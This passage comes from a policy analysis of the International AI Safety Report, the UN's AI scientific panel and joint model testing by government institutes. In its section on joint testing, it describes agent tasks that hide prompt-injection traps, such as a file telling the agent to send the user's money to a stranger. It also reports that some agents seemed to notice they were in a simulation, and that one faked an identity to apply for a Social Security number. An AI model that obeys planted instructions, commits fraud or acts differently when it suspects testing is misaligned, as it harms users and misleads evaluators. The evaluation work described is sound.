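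This uncertainty may not go away. A researcher who measured how much AI helps with making an actual weapon could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, so some may know more than the report's readers. Across the report's three editions, the public evidence has grown from almost none to a fair amount about knowledge and planning, but there is still very little about whether anyone could carry out an attack.

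### Objections to the report and the replies

People have disagreed about the report's scope since the interim version, and the second edition narrowed it, the opposite of what Seoighe had requested. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The 2026 edition dropped these to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, though it added a section on human autonomy. Bengio says the focus changed because rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because the UN panel covers the broader effects.

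This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the report now focuses mostly on the subjects with the least evidence. A health ministry worried about biased medical advice has to look elsewhere.

Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full editions, has complained about a "drastic shift" in AI safety from evidence to speculation about existential risk. Yet he called the report an important evidence-based overview, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. His involvement is some reassurance that sceptics have a say. The report also supports his complaint in places, stating that the case for some risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

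Britain's role also raises doubts about the report's independence. The British government commissioned the report, owns the copyright and runs the secretariat from an institute whose work the report cites. Bengio has said it was important to him that Britain agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. There is no sign that British officials changed a finding. But a country that distrusts Britain has only these assurances to rely on, which is a good reason to find the international host that the participants say they want.

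Many of the sources are recent papers that have not been peer reviewed, or documents that AI companies published about their own products. The 2024 rules allow such sources if they are of high quality. The writers mark company research with an asterisk in the references, so readers can see how often claims depend on it. Claims in the section on biological weapons do so very often. Waiting for peer review would remove some weak studies, but the report would then describe models that people no longer use.

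Bengio's own position is harder to defend with a rule. He has the final say over a text that must be neutral on policy, but he also campaigns for action in his own name. In his September speech to the Security Council, he urged governments to act now. Climate scientists also speak out, but no single IPCC author can settle the wording of a summary. In the second edition, the writers respond that they "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which may be true in practice despite the chair's published powers. The secretariat has not published how often he overruled the panel, which a critic who suspects him of overstating the risks would probably want to know.

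### The missing American nominee

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department to the panel for the first report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, nearly six months into Trump's second term, still included a lawyer from the same department. By February 2026, the United States was no longer on the list. The other 29 countries on the panel for the first full edition, including China, were all on the panel for the second.

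American officials gave feedback on drafts of the new edition, but Bengio confirmed at the time of publication that the US government had declined to back it. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision, so the reason is unknown.

Officials may have objected to the content. They may also have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, since Trump had ordered the country out of the IPCC and dozens of other organisations a few weeks earlier. But that doesn't fully explain why the United States did not put its name to a scientific report on AI, because it endorsed the New Delhi summit's political declaration on AI the same month.

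The absence probably made little difference to the findings, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. It could have a larger effect on how the report is used, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the government with the most influence over frontier developers no longer has a member on the panel.

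## What does the UN scientific panel add, and is it independent?

The UN's scientific panel covers more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including how AI affects poorer countries, and no government can edit its text. Its independence from the AI industry and the UN's own offices is harder to judge, because it has published little about its members' interests, its funding or its methods. The United States openly objected to the panel in the General Assembly and forced a vote on the panel's members, whereas it dropped out of the International AI Safety Report without giving a public reason.

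### Resolution 79/325

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI. They began negotiating its terms in January 2025. A June 2025 draft explicitly restricted the panel to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, sets out the panel's final terms. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Every year they must produce a report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add thematic briefs when they see a need. The reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, who brief the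 Assembly up to twice a year. According to the Assembly's record, governments adopted these terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The military exclusion means the panel can study only part of some of the gravest risks. For example, it can study whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army make one.

Secretary-General António Guterres ran an open call for members and recommended 40 people. The rules allowed no UN employees and no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN agencies and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, a machine-written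 summary of a UN announcement. The members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

### The vote of 117 to 2

Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

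The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the organisation should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She added that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

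About a week later, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP (2026)). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links this position to doubts about the risks of AI, noting that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

The American argument is weak as an objection to the panel, which summarises research and can't regulate anything, but it is stronger as an objection to the panel and the Global Dialogue together. Resolution 79/325 requires the panel to present its report at the Dialogue, and in 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. A government that wants no such governance has some reason to oppose scientific work that feeds into it. But the United States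 had let the resolution that set up both bodies pass without a vote six months earlier.

Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but said the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

### The dispute over links to governments

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the main dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence over the panel. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance.

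Governments could not agree on detailed rules either, so they adopted Resolution 79/325, which Oweke says was vague and adopted "out of political expediency". At the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. The resolution doesn't specify who should write these rules for the AI panel. On the day of the vote, Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. In June, British diplomats were still asking whether the panel would publish its methods.

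The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, did explain some of them that month. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, seven working groups drafted the report, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group made urgent editorial decisions. Each member could then sign off on the whole text or have an objection stated at the end of the report. Nobody objected, and Bengio stressed that no single member could veto the majority's view.

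None of these steps lets governments change the wording. In that respect, the rich countries got what they wanted, and the panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC. The disadvantage, as with the International AI Safety Report, is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

### What the preliminary report covers

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 virtual ones. Its subjects range from AI research and security to farming, jobs, human rights and child safety.

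The United Nations panel's most useful addition is probably its coverage of poorer countries and less widely spoken languages. It cites research on machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region would learn more from this than from a model's score on an English-language medical exam.

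The panel also discusses benefits and the conditions they depend on. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results on practice maths problems by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring version largely avoided this harm. An education ministry could use this finding when choosing which product to buy.

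The panel writes that some countries have AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules and compliance costs". It also finds no common mechanism for managing risk and little coordination between jurisdictions, but adds that "fragmentation is not fate". The passage gives no example of two contradictory laws and cites only Stanford's *AI Index*. Chinese content rules and American purchasing rules do conflict, but most of the duties that large jurisdictions place on developers differ without contradicting each other.

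The panel's more useful finding is that the real-world effects of governance instruments are rarely measured. It counts over 40 types of instrument, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary commitments by companies, but does not list them all. Some have no means of measurement, and others record only what goes into a scheme, not what it achieves. The panel also writes that most of the necessary instruments already exist, which is hard to know if their effects are so rarely measured.

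The panel admits to large gaps in the evidence:

- Economists can't yet say whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up to faster growth. Forecasts for the next ten years range from less than 1% of extra productivity to 5–7% of extra output.
- Research doesn't support a clear conclusion about jobs. American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations have seen relative employment fall by about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect.
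- Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but nobody knows how much this adds to the danger of a deliberate pandemic.
- There is no standard way to measure AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its whole life cycle.

The panel takes the contrast between American and Danish workers as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so part of the contrast could come from which workers the researchers studied.

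The panel's report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the relevant chapter says roughly 60%, for the United States alone, compared with 1940. The report also says that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser surged by 1,000%, but the rise it describes, from between 20 and 30 to 423, is at least 1,300%. Neither slip changes a conclusion, but outside reviewers would probably have caught both. The panel does not mention any outside review of the report, which it presents as a basis for wider consultation with external experts.

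### Advice from a panel that may not advise

Governments disagree about what they want from the panel. At the June meeting, the group of developing countries asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India warned the panel against prescribing policy. Bengio told delegates that the panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it.

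The panel's text sometimes breaks the rule against making recommendations. It says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. Both statements are recommendations, even if many governments would agree with them. Strict neutrality may be unrealistic for experts who think the danger is serious, but breaking the rule gives critics such as the United States an easy argument against the panel.

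In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) objects to the idea of neutrality itself, arguing that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. He also sees a contradiction in the panel's report, in which the panel warns that a few companies control AI while encouraging poorer countries to adopt it quickly, mostly on those companies' chips, clouds and models. The panel does acknowledge that countries can gain access to AI and still lose practical control over it. McNeil wants the panel to recommend reforms that would redistribute that control, but its mandate bars it from making recommendations.

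### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and produces a co-chairs' summary, not a negotiated agreement. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, according to the United Nations (2026).

Tanner and colleagues reported that in the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building capacity first and most other groups ranked safety first. The June meeting in New York followed the same pattern, with delegates from Nepal, Egypt, Uganda and Pakistan asking mostly about computing power, data, skills and finance.

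The ranking helps explain why the panel can't keep the support of most UN members if it writes only about frontier risks. It doesn't show that governments are unconcerned about safety, since many have nobody who can test a model.

The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Before then, the panel plans thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but in July it gave no dates for them. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) suggested nine topics, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. The briefs matter because, without one, governments would wait ten months for the panel's assessment of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened less than two weeks after the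 preliminary report came out. Oweke cautions that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### Members' interests and the panel's money

Resolution 79/325 requires panel members to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel's preliminary report contains no declarations of individual interests. The report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from in-kind support.

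Tucker and colleagues write that this is not evidence of capture. They are not opponents of the project either, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. The Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, the website that published their criticism.

Ressa responded in June that the panel has had safeguards from the start, including continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. Members have also promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. According to Tucker and colleagues, the IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosure forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

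These safeguards may work well, but outsiders have only Ressa's word for it. The panel could publish its members' declarations with little effort, which would answer much of the criticism. The case for publishing the amounts of voluntary contributions is equally strong, because resolution 79/325 asks for these contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors without the amounts arguably meets the wording of that request without providing full transparency.

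The panel needs donors. The General Assembly gave it UN staff support only "within existing resources", and Bengio asked governments at the June briefing to pay for more in-person meetings. All three donor governments have nationals on the panel, though so do 34 other countries. Tucker and colleagues propose a common fund, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular piece of work.

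### Members from technology companies

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry, given that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

There is a good argument for including the four members who work in industry, because companies build nearly all frontier models and the panel would know less about how those models work without them. The four can't outvote the other 36 or veto a finding. They could still have influence in a working group of five or six people, particularly on technical points that the others can't check. Readers can't tell whether that happened without knowing who wrote what and who stepped aside from which discussions. Members with university posts may also have industry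 grants or shares, so counting employers probably understates the conflicts of interest.

### The UN's own role

The panel's independence from the UN gets less attention. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. They asked for support from across the UN system instead, but the office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. Staff from other UN agencies served as rapporteurs. The editors came from the United Nations University and reported to the panel on content, which is a sensible protection for its independence.

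Even so, the UN panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind. It calls a permanent UN platform for dialogue with AI companies "one promising option" and suggests that a fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Each view is defensible, and the panel says the platform would complement other forums. But readers should expect to see the panel's reasoning when it suggests more work for the UN, as they would if an industry-supported panel recommended more work for industry.

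The head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, also overstated what the panel had done. In the UN's press release, he called the realities the panel describes "independently verified". The panel summarised existing research, most of which others still need to check.

### Consensus and disagreement

The panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreements, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member necessarily endorses every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this hides what governments most need to see, and ask the panel to set out competing views and use fixed terms for uncertainty.

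The criticism is only partly fair. The economics chapter shows plainly how far forecasts differ, and no member used the right to record an objection. But the panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as agents gain more autonomy. It does not mention that some experts think such a catastrophe is implausible, although the International AI Safety Report does.

Ressa described the effect of consensus differently. She told the Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, publishing the disagreements would make the report more alarming in some places and less alarming in others, and governments can't tell from the agreed text which places those are.

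### Developers' data

The panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel relies on evidence from the same developers, or from organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

Their main example is weak because the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, an independent evaluator. The panel also took many of its benchmark scores from Epoch AI. The criticism applies more to the pages on cyberattacks. The account of Anthropic's Mythos model finding a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system relies on Anthropic's own publications, and the figures on Firefox come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and had used the model.

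No panel could avoid such sources entirely, because only the developer and its partners had access to Mythos at the time. But the panel could mark them, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk.

### The priority given to frontier risk

According to Tucker and colleagues, the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. The report's contents don't support this claim very well. Most of the seven chapters on particular subjects concern society, the economy, rights, culture and governance, and the panel discusses biased systems, surveillance and sexual deepfakes in several places.

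The emphasis is clearer in how the co-chairs presented the report. In the United Nations press release, Bengio said science can't guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", and Ressa spoke of risks "to our species". Bengio told the Assembly that members chose the seven themes together, but the panel hasn't explained why the summary includes some findings and not others. That part of the complaint is valid whichever risks a reader thinks most important.

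### A definition without makers

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped the references to human-defined objectives and design, and the EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The panel describes "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this wording will overlook the people responsible for AI.

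Makers can be held responsible under a definition that doesn't mention them, and the report's other chapters do discuss companies' choices. The panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions" and describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". But legislators could copy the definition without the other chapters, as often happens with definitions.

The OECD's definition was the best-established common language that governments had, and the EU had based its own definition on it. The panel regrets fragmentation, yet it has added another definition without explaining what was wrong with the OECD's.

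### One assessment or two

Britain, which runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, asked at the June meeting how the panel would avoid duplicating the report. The panel and the report differ in several ways.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | About 30 writers, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
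| **Subjects** | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI |
| **Final decision** | Bengio, as chair | The members together, with no veto |
| **Secretariat** | Britain's AI Security Institute, with Mila | UN digital office |
| **US government** | No nominee since 2026 | Voted against the appointments |

Pouget and colleagues recommended a similar division of work in 2024. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap little on languages, farming, schools and inequality, particularly since the report dropped several social subjects from its second edition.

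The United Nations panel's report overlaps heavily with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on frontier risks, and it is a poor check on that report in this area. The panel cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma, the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and the finding that current governance instruments are insufficient. A minister who read the same conclusion in both reports might think two groups of scientists had reached it separately, when one had partly relied on the other. The panel also used many other sources, so its report still offers some protection against a danger that the safety report missed.

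Bengio's two roles make the overlap worse, but the problem is limited because he shares the UN panel's chair with Ressa and can't overrule its other members, whereas he has the final say over the International AI Safety Report. He also knows both projects well enough to prevent needless repetition. But he would be in an awkward position if the panel's members concluded that the International AI Safety Report had made a serious mistake. Contributing to both projects would also take a lot of time. Most panel members attended two or three meetings a week before the panel's July report, and few experts can do that for two assessments.

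There is still a good case for keeping both the panel and the International AI Safety Report. The report can go into more technical detail, and the panel can reach governments that had no part in the report and might not trust it. The panel would be a better check on the report if neither of its co-chairs had led the report, and if it went back to the original studies on frontier risks and stated where it disagreed with the report. The US government supports neither assessment.

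The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review of the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Governments could then require published declarations of interest and a clearer division of work. They could also reopen the dispute, which developing countries lost in 2025, over governments' influence on the panel.

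## Can governments compare test results and incidents across borders?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports can only be as consistent as the tests and incident records they summarise. Government institutes have made progress on tests, mostly by running the same ones together and working out why their scores differed. Progress on incident records is slower, and developers still decide how much outsiders see of some of the most important evidence.

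### Chance differences between scores

Suppose institutes in two countries each use 50 tasks to test how well the same model breaks into computers. One finds that the model completes 20 tasks (40%) and the other 27 (54%). With so few tasks, a gap that large can easily arise by chance, so the scores may not reflect a real disagreement.

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the institutes repeated the exercise with similar tasks. Here it is √(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.54 × 0.46/50), or about 9.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the observed gap. If each institute used 400 tasks and got the same percentages, the interval would be much narrower.

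| | 50 tasks each | 400 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20 and 27 | 160 and 216 |
| Gap | 14 points | 14 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −5 to 33 points | 7 to 21 points |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by chance | About 16% | Less than 0.01% |

This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples. If both institutes used the same 50 tasks, they could learn more by comparing results task by task. Perhaps the model completed the same 20 tasks in both countries and 7 more in the second. If the set-ups were equally good, all 7 differences would be in the same direction less than 2% of the time. Or perhaps the model completed 15 tasks only in the second country and 8 only in the first. The totals would still be 20 and 27, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the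 time. Institutes that exchange only their totals can't tell these cases apart.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

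If two institutes test the same model and get different results, a large sample can show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not what caused it. One institute may have given the model better tools, more attempts or clearer instructions.

### The network of institutes

Much of what governments know about these effects comes from a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

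The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and name, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name leaves out "safety", which the United States had already dropped from the name of its own institute. Under the narrower mandate, governments that disagree about regulation can still work together on how to measure a model.

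China is not a member and put forward its own initiative on shared evaluation in July 2026. That month, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). If two groups of countries develop separate test methods, a ministry in a country outside both groups may receive two scores for the same model with no way to reconcile them.

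### Three joint tests

The network has run three joint exercises, each designed to study the testing rather than to rate the models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Six, all anonymous: four tested as agents, two used as graders |
| **Languages** | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| **Subjects** | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to misuse, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

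In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same maths problems. Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, and the other two recorded about 95% and 96%. The three teams exchanged code and logs, and found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long it let the model reason. Once the settings matched, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. A minister who saw only the original figures might have concluded that the Americans had a better version of the model.

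On a reading test, the institutes used different prompts on purpose. The American team told the model to reason step by step and refined its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The British team gave basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. Each team's margin of error was less than half a point, so chance can't explain the gap. Neither score is wrong, because the American one is closer to what the model can do when someone puts effort into the prompt, which matters for misuse, and the British one is closer to what a casual user would see.

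The February 2025 exercise exposed a problem with automatic grading. The institutes used AI models to mark the answers, and the marks looked fairly similar across languages, but native speakers who checked the answers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The reviewers also disagreed among themselves about what counted as an acceptable answer, even within one language.

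The third exercise was the largest, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in the part on fraud and leaks. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%.

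Those figures reflect both safety and competence. An agent failed a trap task if it refused the innocent request, and on some innocent tasks it also failed if it couldn't work the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the innocent tasks. A low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent did harm in every task it failed, and a more capable model could score better without being any more cautious.

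The AI graders in the third exercise disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were too lenient for most languages. In one case, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders mistook this for a harmless request.

A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for an American Social Security number, while describing the task as an exercise and warning against doing it in real life. It is hard to know whether such an agent would have behaved the same way outside a test.

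### What changed the hacking scores

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part of the third exercise. They tested two open models, called E and F, on two sets of puzzles and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Model E solved roughly two-thirds of one set and a tenth of the other. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents found ways around the missing tool. So small changes don't always matter as much as they did in the 2024 pilot. Both models were fairly weak, though, and a stronger one might have made better use of extra tools or time.

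The number of attempts matters because models solve many tasks only some of the time. Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt. An institute that reports the average over ten attempts will score it at about 30%. An institute that counts the task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds will report it as solved about 97% of the time. The average is more useful for judging how reliable a product is, while counting any success is more useful for judging what an attacker who can keep trying could do.

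The official accounts disagree on one result. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. UK AISI's shorter account reports the reverse. Somebody presumably swapped the labels, and a reader who saw only the summary would not know about the discrepancy.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used software written by CAISI, the American testing centre. All three exercises relied largely on open models, so they provide little evidence about whether the institutes could jointly test an unreleased American model.

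### The network's first guide

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its members' first agreed guide, *Best Practice* (2026). The guide separates marking from prompting, two parts of a test that people often confuse. Evaluators should always mark answers using the same criteria and graders, but they may give different models different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do.

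That freedom tempts evaluators to keep adjusting their prompts until the score looks right. The guide therefore tells them to refine the prompts on one set of questions and report results on a separate set they haven't looked at. As a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% of the questions are used for refining the prompts and the rest for the final score.

Some of the advice covers easily missed problems. Companies that host a model may run a compressed version that performs worse, so two institutes can test different versions under the same name. Models sometimes find the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. The questions may also have been in the training data, which is why evaluators keep some private. Evaluators should report any sign that a model recognised the test, but the absence of such signs doesn't rule it out.

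The guide covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on how much AI helps people do harm. Those are the areas where governments disagree most about the danger. UK AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents next. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, says the centre is accepting public comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people.

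### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It needs no agreement to test a Chinese open-weight model, because it can download one. A Chinese institute could do the same with American open-weight models but not with the strongest closed ones, so the two countries can't check each other's models equally well.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. A comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows that the two accounts agree more than those numbers suggest.

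| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |
| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science test, so it was not running a damaged copy of the model. The gap appears on tests DeepSeek left out of its report. Leaked questions could explain part of the gap, since a model may do better on public tests that resemble its training data. DeepSeek may also have chosen tests on which its model did well. CAISI says it committed to its own list of tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against the same kind of selection.

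The eight-month figure still depends on CAISI's choices. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek scored about 200 points below Opus 4.6, which means that Opus would solve about three-quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and maths, but a government that cared mainly about maths would have found almost no lag.

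### The joint test of Kimi K3

Two governments took part in the test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The results appeared a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

- On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program. The best models did so on 20 on average.
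- In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average. The best American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the previous leading open model, reached 11.
- It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two strongest models managed six and seven.

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide. The simulated network also had no defenders. The two institutes warned that their overall estimate for the model was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark.

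The institutes also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for estimating how far China is behind, but a poor guide to what criminals can use. The public versions of the American models have safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026), citing separate work by UK AISI, concluded that open models were closing the gap.

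British participation makes the result more credible abroad, but the two institutes tested the model jointly and published one set of results, so a shared mistake would have gone unnoticed. It would be more persuasive if Singapore or Japan repeated the test without seeing the American scores.

### Political framing

The presentation of these tests has been political. When NIST published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it described the work as a response to Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman,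 2026) reports that American diplomats must now use "super intelligence" too.

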